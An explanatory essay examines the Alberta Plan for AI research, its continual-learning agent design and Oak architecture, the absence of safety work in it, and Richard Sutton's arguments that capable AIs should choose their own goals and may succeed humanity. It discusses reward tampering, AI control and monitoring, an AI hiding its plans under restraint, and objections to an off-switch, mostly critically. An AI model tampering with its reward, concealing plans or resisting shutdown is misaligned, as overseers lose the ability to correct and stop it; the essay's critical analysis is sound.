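# The Absence of Safety and Control Research in the Alberta Plan for AI Research

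## The Alberta Plan and the organisations that follow it

The Alberta Plan is a research programme for building artificial agents that keep learning for as long as they run. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) divides the work into twelve steps and was written for the five to ten years after its publication. Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski were then professors at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada. Their field is reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Sutton helped found the field and shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for that work.

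None of the plan's twelve steps concerns safety research, meaning work to keep an AI system from causing serious harm, including work on its goals and on human control of it. Sutton has also argued publicly, speaking for himself, for a form of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. How much the gap in the plan matters depends a good deal on what kind of agent its steps would produce.

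### The agent

*The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) describes an agent as something that acts with some autonomy, responds to its input and has a purposeful effect on its later input. Everything else is the agent's world, or environment. Time is divided into short, equal steps. On each step the agent sends out an action and receives an observation, which usually gives an incomplete picture of the world, and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's only aim is to maximise the total reward.

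In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Sutton gave the example of software that routes internet packets and improves with experience. The router's observation might be the length of its queues, its action the choice of an outgoing line, and its reward the negative of each packet's delay.

There are several ways to add up rewards. A discounted sum, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, uses a γ slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. One can also sum over a fixed period or take the average reward per step. The Alberta Plan switches to the average in its middle steps, which suits an agent that runs with no natural end. Sutton prefers all of these to the older idea of a goal as a state to reach, because a target state cannot express an ongoing goal, such as keeping queues short.

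He also places the source of the reward in the world, outside the agent's direct control. An agent that acts on the world may still affect that source indirectly. For instance, the router might learn to corrupt the clock that measures delay. Safety researchers call it reward tampering when an agent raises its reward by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task.

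The plan divides the agent into four parts. It takes them, with small changes, from a "common model" that Sutton believes psychology, economics, neuroscience, control theory and AI already share.

Perception boils the history of observations and actions down to a summary, the state, which the other parts use. It works recursively: the new state comes from the previous state, the latest observation and the last action, so the agent never has to reread its whole past. The policy maps the state to an action, and has to do so fast. The value function estimates how much reward will follow from a state if the agent carries on with its current policy. Written out for the discounted case, the value of state *s* under policy π is

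v_π(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | start in *s*, follow π],

where E stands for the expected, or average, outcome. Sutton compares this estimate to an intuition, since the agent can call it up at once without any justification. The last part, the transition model, predicts which state and how much reward would follow a given action.

In planning, the agent uses its model to improve its policy. If the router's model predicts that sending the next batch down a certain line will congest it, and the value function rates congested states low, the policy shifts away from that line without the agent having to send any packets. Planning runs in the background, a little on every step, while perception, the policy and the value function must run within the step. Sutton and colleagues allow the agent extra policies and value functions for quantities other than reward, but the primary policy, which chooses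 the agent's actions, is optimised only for reward.

The Alberta Plan describes its overall aim as agents that "come to predict and control their sensory input signals", especially reward. "Control" here is an engineering term for an agent's influence over its own inputs and reward. Two of the plan's twelve steps have "Control" in their titles, and both are about algorithms for choosing actions well. This is different from human control, which is people's ability to direct, correct or stop an agent.

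### Four commitments

Much of this is standard reinforcement learning, but the plan's commitments about how the agent may learn set it apart.

The Alberta Plan calls for learning from ordinary experience, the running stream of observations, actions and rewards. It gives no priority to special training sets, human assistance or access to the inner workings of the environment. It accepts that human input can improve a system's performance, but objects that this input does not grow with computing power. Sutton had already made this argument in 2019 in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on how AI researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, only for search and learning to do better in the long run.

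Temporal uniformity is the rule that learning and planning work the same way at every moment. The agent has no training period after which it is finished, so it keeps changing for as long as it is in use. If it learns at all, it learns on every step, and if it builds its own representations or sets itself subtasks, the procedures for doing that run on every step too. The Alberta Plan describes the rule as partly a self-imposed discipline and acknowledges that departing from it may be better in some situations.

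Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed base the case for continual learning on what they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, fitted to the part of the world it has met, and the agent has to learn again when it moves to another part. Sutton contrasts this with large language models, whose weights (the numbers that store what a network has learned) stay fixed while people use them. When interviewers at Sequoia Capital objected that the coding tool Cursor does update some of its models from user data, Javed agreed that this counts as continual learning. He thought it inefficient, since it pools the data of thousands of users into one shared update and cannot teach one user's copy something particular.

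The Alberta Plan favours methods that scale with computing power, and it also considers how an agent should use limited computation. Such an agent must trade off reacting quickly against choosing well, and the plan opts for short time steps and quick reactions. The agent's policy may produce an action that delays the decision while the agent plans a better one, as a chess player waits until she is sure of a move.

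The remaining commitment concerns environments that contain other intelligent agents. There the agent may learn to communicate, cooperate and compete, and must account for how the environment responds to its actions. The plan includes people here, both as part of the environment and as partners whose abilities an agent might extend. It calls this extension "intelligence amplification" and gives cognitive assistants and prostheses as examples.

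### The twelve steps

Sutton and colleagues study each problem first in the simplest setting where it arises, then in harder ones. The steps fall into four groups.

- Steps 1 and 2 are about representation, the features in terms of which a system describes its situation. In Step 1 the features are fixed and the problem is to learn quickly and robustly while the target keeps moving; in Step 2 the system also has to make new features from old ones and throw out the less promising.
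- Steps 3 to 6 extend this to prediction and control over time. They cover predictions of signals other than reward, "actor-critic" learning (a policy that acts and a value function that criticises it), average reward, and test problems that never end.
- Steps 7 to 9 add planning with a model. They include a first complete prototype, which looks only one step ahead at a time and which the authors warned would be "perhaps not all that impressive", and then methods for deciding which imagined situations deserve the agent's limited planning time.
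- Steps 10 to 12 are about abstraction and larger prototypes. Step 10 gives the agent subtasks and learned skills, Step 11 is the Oak architecture, and in Step 12 an agent has to amplify the speed and decision-making of a second agent, which may be a person.

Step 1 gives a fair idea of the grain of the work. A simple learner multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to produce an output y. When the correct answer y* arrives, it adjusts every weight:

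wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ (y* − y) xᵢ.

An expert usually picks one step size α for all the weights. Under the Alberta Plan, the system would instead learn a separate step size αᵢ for each weight, so that weights on relevant features change quickly and the rest barely change.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that Step 2, which he now describes as continual deep learning, is almost the most important of the twelve because it makes everything else possible. Current networks that learn from one example after another tend to lose what they learned before, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks this can be fixed. Part of his solution is to give each weight its own step size, usually a tiny one, so that a new example changes only the weights it should. The other part is to keep adding random units to the network, which the learning process tests and then keeps or discards. Continual backprop, an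 algorithm of this kind, has been published in *Nature*. Sutton hopes for a new generation of such methods within a couple of years, so by his own account work on this early step is still going on.

The Alberta Plan says that its steps are not in strict order and that people are expected to start at any of them. It describes the last steps as the least concrete and calls itself a working draft that will continue to be edited. Work on robotics and intelligence amplification was to run alongside these steps, following sequences that had not yet been written.

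### Oak

Oak is the most ambitious of the designs, and Sutton named his company after it. It addresses the problem that an agent acts in small steps but needs to plan in larger ones. A person deciding whether to travel to another city thinks about taking a flight, not about each muscle movement involved. Sutton wants the agent to discover such larger steps itself, without a designer listing them.

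The main device is the option, a learned skill made up of a way of acting and a condition for stopping. The agent learns its options from subtasks, and the subtasks come from features. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) shows this sequence in a toy world of two rooms joined by a single hallway cell. The agent starts in one room, and reaching a goal cell in the other gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Each step in a patch between the start and the hallway gives a reward of −1, and all other moves give 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the best route goes round the patch and reaches the goal on the eighteenth move, for a return of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

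Take "being in the hallway" as the feature. The subtask is to collect as much ordinary reward as possible on the way and then to stop somewhere with the feature present. To encourage that, the agent scores stopping in state *s* as

estimated value of *s* + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) xᵢ(s).

Here xᵢ(s) is the strength of the feature in that state, wᵢ is the feature's current weight in the value function, and w̄ᵢ is one of the highest weights it takes over time. The bracketed term is a bonus for attaining the feature. The bonus makes sense only for features whose worth rises and falls. For example, the route to a charging point matters to a robot mainly when its battery is low. The agent learns the skill in advance so that it can use it when the feature matters.

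Solving the hallway subtask yields an option that takes the agent around the patch of negative reward. The agent then learns a model of where the option ends and how much reward the agent collects along the way, so planning can treat the entire walk as a single move. Sutton and colleagues compared this option with a more conventional one that ignores reward and takes the shortest path to the hallway, through the patch. They gave the planner accurate models in every case. Planning always found the best policy eventually, but it did so much faster with the reward-respecting option. The shortest-path option, learned without regard to reward, was seldom part of a good plan and made planning slower than having no option at all.

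The process described so far is Step 10, the STOMP progression (SubTask, Option, Model, Planning). Step 11, Oak, adds selection. The agent continually assesses the usefulness of its features, subtasks, options and models. If an option's model never helps in planning, the agent should eventually delete the model, the option and its subtask, and replace them with a subtask for an untried feature. A new set of features changes the subtasks, options, models and planning that depend on it. The plan also includes an "option keyboard", which lets the agent combine skills like notes in a chord.

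Sutton now spells the name OaK, for Options and Knowledge. In the abstract of a 2025 lecture, *The OaK Architecture* (Amii, 2025), he puts creating new features at the front of the progression. He also requires every component to learn continually and every weight to have its own learned step size. He describes the lecture's subject as how superintelligence can arise from an agent's experience. In July 2026 he presented the architecture at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in China. According to a Chinese press report, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), he spoke of giving the agent full power to define subproblems. He also said that nobody can build OaK yet, and that artificial general intelligence might take five, ten or twenty years.

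The designers of an Oak agent would choose its reward and general learning procedures. The agent would later form its own concepts, skills and intermediate goals and keep replacing them, so the designers could not tell from the initial design what these would be.

### From DeepMind's Edmonton office to Oak Lab

The Alberta Plan came out of Edmonton, home to the University of Alberta and a DeepMind office. DeepMind, the London AI company that Google acquired in 2014, announced the office in 2017 as its first research office outside Britain. The Logic's *Why DeepMind Alberta won’t be part of Google’s AI future* (2023) describes an office centred on Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, and above all on Sutton. The office opened with ten employees, according to *UAlberta Expertise Brings DeepMind Lab to Edmonton*, published by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), a research institute in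 the same city. Its three leaders kept their positions at Amii, and the plan's title page accordingly lists the university, Amii and DeepMind Alberta.

Alphabet soon decided to close the office. The Canadian Press' *Alphabet to close Edmonton office of AI subsidiary DeepMind* (2023) reported the decision on 24 January 2023, days after Google's parent company had announced 12,000 job cuts. According to Bloomberg News' *Alphabet’s DeepMind Lays Off Some Staff, Closes Canadian Office*, an internal memo gave cost as the reason; Edmonton was the only DeepMind site outside a Google-managed building. Researchers could move to another office, but Sutton was considering a new venture in Alberta. In The Logic's *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google’s DeepMind*, he called the decision worse for DeepMind than for his own group, and said that he hoped the venture would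 give him the "flexibility to maintain focus and pace".

He announced one that May, at a conference in Edmonton. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* describes the proposed institute, Openmind, as a donor-funded, non-profit network of researchers dedicated to carrying out the Alberta Plan, with its results open to all. Sutton's partners were two former DeepMind colleagues, Joseph Modayil and Melanie Marvin. Openmind started work in November 2023 with 4.8 million dollars from the Canadian arm of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. According to Academica's *UAlberta professor launches Openmind Research Institute with Huawei funding*, which summarises reporting by the *Globe and Mail*, neither Openmind nor Huawei would claim intellectual property in the research, and Sutton would run the institute separately from his university post. Openmind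 insisted that Huawei could not influence its work. Huawei had faced restrictions on working with Canadian universities since 2021, but could still deal with individual researchers.

Sutton joined Keen Technologies in September 2023, between the announcement of Openmind and its opening, and kept his posts at Amii and the university. John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, founded Keen in 2022 to work on artificial general intelligence. The company is based in Dallas, has a team spread over several countries, and raised 20 million dollars in its first funding round from investors including Nat Friedman, Patrick Collison, Tobi Lütke and the venture firm Sequoia Capital. Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) links Sutton's work at Keen to the Alberta Plan and gives 2030 as the date by which he and Carmack hoped to have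 a genuine AI prototype.

On 13 July 2026 Sutton said that he and Javed were leaving Keen to found Oak Lab. The parting sounds friendly. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him praising Carmack and Keen before describing "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". Both companies focus on reinforcement learning and on learning during operation, but Sutton seems to want more change in the foundations. He called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI* reports that the new company is in Toronto and that it eventually hopes to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan as it acts while using only 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed conceded to Sequoia Capital that this is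 impossible with current technology, since just keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably use more than 20 watts. He thinks it could become possible in five to ten years.

Oak Lab is small and plans to grow slowly. Javed said that he and Sutton already had most of the initial team in mind, people who had thought about these ideas for a long time, and that the team would grow to "maybe a handful or two or three". Sutton said in the same conversation that he had talked to his hosts that day about investing.

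Sutton and Javed now work at Oak Lab, and Carmack's Keen continues without them. In July 2026, 胡 still introduced Sutton as a professor at the University of Alberta. His Amii profile, from before his move to Oak Lab, lists him as Amii's chief scientific advisor and as the founder of Openmind, where Modayil and Marvin were his original partners. Bowling and Pilarski were Amii fellows and professors at the university in 2023. Neither was among the three people who set out to build Openmind or the two who founded Oak Lab, and Sutton's statements on behalf of those ventures are not evidence of his co-authors' opinions.

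## What the plan and its allies say about safety

The fourteen-page Alberta Plan has two sentences on what its success would mean for the world. In the first, Sutton and colleagues predict that understanding computational intelligence will profoundly affect the economy, society and individual lives. In the second, they concede that the consequences are hard to foresee and that "every powerful technology contains the potential for abuse", but they are "convinced" that more far-sighted and complex intelligence "will overall be good for the world".

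Bowling and Pilarski cowrote these sentences, so all three authors shared this much optimism, at least in October 2022. They give no argument for it. The only specific danger they name is abuse, which is people misusing a technology, as when a fraudster uses a capable agent against victims. An agent that does damage while pursuing the reward its designers chose is a different problem, and only the remark about unforeseeable consequences could cover it. The word "far-sighted" is little reassurance either, because in reinforcement learning a far-sighted agent gives weight to distant rewards, regardless of what it is rewarded for.

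The Alberta Plan's twelve steps omit safety research, but nothing in the document rejects it as needless or harmful. Omitting a subject is weaker evidence of what anyone believes than rejecting it or explicitly ranking it below other work, because people leave subjects out for many reasons, including that somebody else is working on them.

### A word search

The October 2022 version of the Alberta Plan never contains the strings "safe", "risk" or "align", even inside longer words such as "safety" or "alignment". "Human" occurs nine times, twice in the reference list. Of the other seven uses, five concern what people contribute to AI systems, such as advice, insight or labelled training data, and two concern people and machines working together, as part of the work on intelligence amplification.

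"Control" occurs 24 times. Four uses refer to the agent's influence over its own input signals, and eleven to the general problem of choosing actions well. Seven refer to steering the planning process, or deciding which imagined situations the agent should think through next. The last two are in the names of a field (control theory) and a test problem about queues, so none of the uses refers to human control.

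The plan could discuss safety without using any of these words, most likely where it discusses reward, which Sutton and colleagues say "defines the ultimate goal of the agent". They take the reward as given. Two of the steps deal with learning and planning with average reward, and another makes the agent's subtasks respect it. No step covers how designers should choose a reward, how they would notice that they had chosen badly, or what they could do about it afterwards. This is probably the plan's most important omission, because the agent's primary policy serves reward alone.

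The Alberta Plan says that methods based on human input and domain knowledge are "not a research priority for us". The remark is about scaling with computing power and doesn't show indifference to human oversight. Still, much current safety work consists of such human input, as when people rate a model's answers so that further training steers it away from harmful ones. The plan makes no exception for this work, so in giving up human input for reasons of scale, it also gives up this way of shaping behaviour.

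### Basic research and individual freedom

Sutton and colleagues say their plan aims at basic understanding and is not concerned with immediate applications. That is a fair reason to leave safety out of Step 1, where a system learns how fast to adjust its weights, but a weaker one for the last steps of the "Roadmap to an AI Prototype", which aim to build complete agents with learned skills and plans. Basic research can also include safety questions, such as what reward to give an agent that will keep operating beyond what its designers anticipated. That question is as fundamental as any of the twelve steps.

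The Alberta Plan also says that it is an attempt at consensus on what its authors' teams do together and does not limit what their members do individually. Readers can therefore infer that safety was not part of the agreed joint programme, but not that Bowling, Pilarski or their students do no safety research. Its authors regarded the plan as a draft and asked readers for related work or plans they might have overlooked. They could add a step on safety without abandoning any stated commitment, provided it did not rely too heavily on human labelling.

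### Intelligence amplification as safety work

The plan's best candidate for safety content is Step 12, in which an agent amplifies a partner's speed and decision-making. Sutton and colleagues foresee two versions. The first, a "computational exo-cerebellum", mainly gives its partner predictions and newly constructed features. They cite Pilarski's Frost Hollow experiments as an early example, in which one agent learned to make predictions and signal them to another, which made the decisions. The second version, an "exo-cortex", multiplies the partner's intelligence by forming its own policies and plans.

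The argument for counting this as safety work is that people who think faster and decide better have a better chance of supervising capable machines. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety agenda, proposes a similar idea called "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge the behaviour of systems more capable than themselves. A working exo-cerebellum might help with this. It also leaves the choice of action with the partner, who can ignore a signal that seems wrong.

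The exo-cortex is harder to defend on these grounds. If a manager accepts every plan that such a system proposes, and her decisions become faster and better on average, the demonstration has succeeded by the plan's criterion. Yet she may no longer understand the decisions well enough to correct them. The criterion also does not depend on what the partner wants, so making a fraudster more effective would count as a success. The partner may also be another machine, in which case no person benefits directly. Step 12 could produce tools for safety research, but as written it does not test whether people can direct, correct or stop the agent.

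### Work elsewhere in Alberta

Public descriptions of Amii, the institute where the plan's three authors have all been fellows, do not show how much safety research they and their colleagues do outside the plan. Amii's *Research* page describes work across a full spectrum of AI, from theory to applications, but does not break it down by subject. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) lists "responsible AI" among the themes of Upper Bound, the institute's annual conference, together with health, critical infrastructure and AI literacy. Responsible AI often means fairness, privacy and accountability, though, and a conference could cover all of these without discussing agents that maximise reward for years.

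So Amii's public programme includes the ethics of AI, but these descriptions do not show how much work is done in Alberta on human control of long-lived agents.

### Openmind

The Openmind Research Institute is the organisation closest to the plan. Sutton said that its purpose was "to understand intelligence well enough to create it with technology" (Golob, 2023, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research*). On its home page in March 2026, the institute called the Alberta Plan its starting point and argued that basic research should establish what is scientifically possible before the next generation of commercial deployments. That order would suit a cautious developer, although the institute does not present it as a precaution.

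The same page lists five open questions. Four are about how minds form, learn in real time, change their own architecture and reason where people have no prior knowledge. The fifth is how synthetic and human minds can "coexist, cohabit, and co-operate". This is the closest to a safety question among the statements of Openmind, Keen and Oak Lab considered here, and it is broader than Step 12 because it concerns living together as well as performance. Its wording suggests two parties who must get along, whereas human control means that people can stop the synthetic minds. A researcher could approach the question with either aim, and the home page gives no method for answering it.

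Openmind has recently begun to work with robots. It has set up a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing with Tashan Technology, supported by the city authorities and the state-owned Shougang Group. Sutton said at the opening that the goal was a safe environment in which robots can learn about their own bodies and the physical world (Financial News, 2026).

"Safe" here seems to mean mainly safe for the robots. In a July 2026 interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai and other media, Sutton said that conventional robots break easily when they learn by trial and error, and that the project needs machines that can keep experimenting for months instead of days. A dedicated space may also protect bystanders, but he did not give that as a reason for it. He also hoped that careful nurturing would bring the robots to mental maturity, and that they would then join human society and serve it. This outlines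 how a learning agent might come to behave well, but leaves open what the robots' reward would be and who could correct a robot that developed badly.

At the May 2023 conference where he announced Openmind, Sutton predicted "mostly good things", according to Taproot Edmonton. He dismissed the fear that AI tools will turn into agents by themselves, arguing that making an agent takes a lot of work. Openmind intends to do that work, so his argument gives no reassurance about its own agents.

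### Keen and Oak Lab

There is little public record of Keen's views on safety. Amii's 2023 announcement of Sutton's partnership with Carmack stresses agency, learning over time, and the search for "AGI signs of life", which the two men meant to establish, advance and document. It quotes Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, calling them visionaries who are "optimistic about AI's future". The abstract of Carmack's 2025 talk, which Amii published, describes a robot that watches a real Atari console through a camera and plays it with a mechanical joystick. Carmack argued that AI research has grown too comfortable with simulations that wait for the agent to move. Neither text names safety as a topic, but both are short promotional pieces, so the omission is poor evidence of how Keen ranks safety internally.

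Neither the founders of Oak Lab nor the hosts raised AI safety in their interview with Sequoia Capital. Sutton and Javed said they wanted to be "super aligned", but they were talking about staff who share their views. One host, Alfred Lin, asked whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right. Sutton answered "I don't think that's true at all" and predicted a more exciting and interesting world for people, though he thought large language models might be at risk.

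Sutton also said that people use post-training, the additional training that follows the main run, to keep a large language model's knowledge correct, and then freeze the result. Oak Lab's greatest ambition is a mind that stays coherent as it keeps learning, "rather than drifting off into crazy land". Javed made a related point about driving simulators, which engineers correct by hand whenever they fail to match the real world. He asked why the agent could not make the corrections instead of a human.

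Both were discussing accuracy and labour, and neither proposed to take away people's authority over the agent. But developers also use post-training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, which is why Shah and colleagues list it among their defences against misuse. Javed does not object to post-training as a starting point, so an Oak agent could start with the same training. It would then keep changing, and Sutton and Javed did not explain what would stop it from unlearning those refusals. Coherence would not be enough, since an agent can put perfectly consistent knowledge to bad use.

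Press accounts of Oak Lab's launch are mostly about efficiency. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports, citing the company's website, that its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, which reduces the computing power and energy needed. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes the first research post, on an algorithm called NetworkIDBD. The algorithm learns to give credit only to signals that help prediction, while a standard training method spreads the blame for each error over all of a network's parameters and so absorbs noise. Launch coverage tends to repeat what is new about a company, so these accounts are little evidence of its other priorities.

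In the Yicai interview, Sutton suggested that an agent might measure its own learning progress and use it as an internal reward, much as a baby gets bored with a toy and moves on. He recommended this as a way to keep learning efficient, but it would also directly affect what the agent pursues. A safety researcher would want to know what happens when the agent's curiosity conflicts with its assigned task. His remarks, like the Sequoia conversation, leave out that question and contain no argument that it is unimportant.

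### Google DeepMind's agenda, heading by heading

Shah and colleagues wrote their agenda for the company whose Edmonton office Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski had led. Their paper is about safety and the Alberta Plan is about building agents, so no one should expect the plan to match it in detail. But comparing the two shows which subjects a safety agenda covers and how many of them the plan touches on at all.

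The DeepMind paper deals with severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It makes four assumptions about how AI will develop and divides the risks into four areas. Misuse occurs when a user tells the system to do harm. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake occurs when the system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an agent burns out a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

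| Heading | Shah and colleagues | Sutton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No human ceiling | AI may exceed human abilities, so overseers will need help from AI | Expect more complex intelligence; nothing on overseeing it |
| Timelines | Powerful AI is plausible by 2030, so safeguards must be quick to apply | A plan for 5–10 years, with no date for any level of ability |
| Acceleration | AI research by AI could leave little time to react | Steady exponential growth in computing power; no feedback loop |
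| Continuity | No large sudden jumps, so developers can test safeguards as they go | A series of prototypes, with no safety tests between them |
| Misuse | Tests for dangerous capabilities, limits on access, monitoring, security | One clause on "the potential for abuse" |
| Misalignment | Train the system to behave as intended, and limit the damage if that fails | Reward defines the goal; no step on choosing or checking it |
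| Mistakes | Outside the paper's scope, with four remedies listed | Several steps aim at more robust learning |
| Structural risks | Outside the paper's scope; they often need new norms or institutions | Agents that communicate, cooperate and compete; no mention of harm |

The plan does best on the risk of mistakes. Shah and colleagues list four remedies for it. The first is to improve the system's capabilities, and an agent that learns robustly in a changing world should make fewer errors from ignorance. The plan includes none of the other three, which are to avoid situations with extreme stakes, to use "shields" that verify an action's safety, and to deploy in stages.

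Better learning helps less with misalignment and may make it worse. A router that corrupts the clock measuring its delays could do so more reliably the better it understands the clock. DeepMind proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a system that does what they want, by improving oversight and finding out where they need it most. In case this fails, they also treat the system as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. In principle, this second line does not depend on how the system learns, so an Alberta agent could work under similar restrictions and monitoring without changes to its learning algorithms.

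Sutton and Carmack hoped for a genuine AI prototype by 2030, and Shah and colleagues consider powerful AI plausible by the same year. Shah and colleagues conclude that developers should prepare safeguards before there is clear evidence of dangerous capabilities, because waiting for that evidence would be too late when the potential harms are severe. The Keen announcement sets the 2030 date but includes no such preparation.

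The DeepMind agenda also has gaps. Shah and colleagues focus on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) and on safeguards that fit the present way of building them. They leave "goal drift", a gradual change in what a system pursues, and the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, and they explain why they gave both lower priority. These are two of the subjects that matter most for an agent meant to learn throughout its life, so Sutton's group could not supply the safety research missing from its plan just by adopting DeepMind's agenda.

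### Openness and misuse

Sutton proposes a remedy for misuse that is almost the opposite of DeepMind's. He told Yicai and other media in July 2026 that greater transparency about frontier knowledge lowers the risk that people will abuse the technology. He considers organisations such as Openmind indispensable for this reason, and because wider knowledge spreads the benefits. This is a position on safety, so he and Openmind do not ignore the subject altogether.

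He did not explain how openness would reduce abuse. It might let many more people find weaknesses and build defences, and make it harder for a small group to keep a powerful technique to itself. Shah and colleagues accept part of this. They want to use AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by quickly repairing flaws in the software of critical infrastructure. But they mostly try to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from the wrong people. They would admit only vetted users to some models, watch for suspicious requests and protect the model's weights from theft. Once anybody can download and run a system, its developer can no longer control who uses it or monitor their requests, and protecting the weights from theft is pointless.

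The risk of publishing AI research depends largely on whether a group releases an understanding of intelligence or a finished agent, because a trained agent with dangerous skills might be used as a weapon and a paper on step sizes could not. Openmind promises to share papers and code, and for now its results are harmless. But this distinction may not last if the Alberta Plan works. Sutton and colleagues want the agent's initial design to be as simple, general and scalable as possible, with its complexity coming from long interaction with the world. If they are right that such a design is enough, anyone with the published design, sufficient computing power and time could train a capable agent and choose its reward.

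Sutton allows one exception to openness. He told Yicai that some core technology needs short-term patent protection because commercial income pays for further research, though he doubts that any technical secret can last. He did not suggest withholding anything for safety reasons. Even if openness curbs abuse by people, as he hopes, it would not correct a badly chosen reward, although outsiders who could read the code would have a better chance of spotting the error.

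## The case for letting AI choose its goals and succeed humanity

Sutton argued against human control of advanced AI years before he cowrote the Alberta Plan. He holds that capable AIs should be free to choose their own goals, and that people should accept AI as a successor. Neither claim implies the other. Free AIs might live alongside people indefinitely, and AI could take over while pursuing goals people gave it.

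### Freedom for capable minds

At a University of Toronto conference in June 2023, Sutton questioned the assumption that an AI's goals should always match human ones. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best possible, and asked who should have the authority to define them. People want different things and still mostly live together in peace. A shopkeeper, for example, can do business with customers whose religion and politics she dislikes. Sutton proposed that some AIs might have the same freedom to want different things, more like citizens than tools, and that people should not expect AIs to share their values more closely than other people do.

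He also considers the alternative wrong. In slides for a talk from about 2015, *Creating Human-level AI*, he defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not coerced. He argued that slavery is immoral and that it fails in the long run because it makes enemies of the enslaved, so "super-intelligent slaves" would be "super-intelligent adversaries". The second argument does not depend on sympathy for machines. A capable AI under constant restraint might have reason to hide its plans, as a prisoner does from guards, while an AI that stood to gain from cooperating would have less reason to do so.

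Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Sutton, speaking to the *Wall Street Journal*, likened creating AI to having a child and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn the child off for doing the wrong thing. Hardly any parent would, but parents do take scissors away from toddlers and courts do lock up dangerous adults, so human freedom has always come with ways of stopping people. The button is horrifying because it would kill the child, whereas switching off an AI that somebody can restart unchanged is perhaps closer to giving it an anaesthetic.

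The definition of slavery also fits reinforcement learning badly, because it requires work against the worker's will. An agent that maximises a reward its designers chose for doing the work has no such conflict. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* similarly argues that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, which need not be the agent's own, so an intelligent servant is conceivable. In the Alberta Plan the agent sets its own subtasks but does not choose its reward, so its designers must give it a goal, and they impose a reward for learning or staying alive just as much as they would impose one for delivering parcels.

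A defender of Sutton could reply that designing a mind so that it never wants to stop serving is worse than coercing one. This objection is serious, but it applies to any designer who picks a reward for a capable agent, including one who follows the Alberta Plan.

According to Rifat, Sutton was careful to say at the Toronto conference that unrestricted autonomy would not suit all AI systems, and gave self-driving vehicles as an example. Rifat does not report the principle behind this exception, which would determine what other systems it covers. Perhaps cars must stay under control because they can kill people, in which case so must any more capable system that is at least as dangerous. Or perhaps cars have no interests to respect. Then only AIs that do have interests are due freedom, and somebody needs a way to recognise them. This would be especially difficult with a continual learner,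 which might start out as a tool and develop interests during use, without a new release to prompt its developers to reconsider its status.

### Cooperation between unequals

People cooperate partly because they have different goals and can all gain, and partly because they can hurt each other. The second reason weakens the comparison with human society, because next to a superintelligence, people would be like the weak creatures David Hume imagined in 1751. These creatures were rational and lived among humans, but were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist. Hume thought that people would owe them kindness, but that justice, which he based on mutual advantage, would not apply.

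Sutton acknowledged the difficulty in his slides, where he wrote that AIs will compete and cooperate with people "just like other people, except with greater diversity and asymmetries". He also called for social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms to make sure that this works out well. The greater asymmetries are a large exception, because the mechanisms that work between people were built by and for beings of roughly similar ability.

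Human societies protect some people who could not protect themselves. A tenant can win in court against a much richer landlord, but only because the state is stronger than both. Affection also protects people, such as infants and the very old. People might be protected from superintelligent AIs in similar ways if the AIs policed one another on humanity's behalf or cared about people. Either would be excellent, but the fact that shopkeepers get on with their customers does not show that either would happen.

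Economists would add that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because her time is worth more in court. This supports Sutton up to a point, since it shows that people could have something to offer, but it doesn't guarantee that they could live on what they were paid. Horses worked for people for millennia, and their numbers collapsed in rich countries once engines became cheaper. A party strong enough to take what it wants also doesn't have to trade. Sutton wrote on the slides that conventional humans will "inevitably" be less important.

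Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who shared the Toronto stage with Sutton, thought such fears owe too much to a view of intelligence as dominance. He said the historical record contains virtually no instances of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed that the aim should be to avoid dominance. Agüera y Arcas may well be right about human groups, since conquerors have usually had better weapons or more soldiers, not better brains. But the record between species is much worse. People hunted the moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, to extinction within a few centuries of arriving, for food rather than out of hostility.

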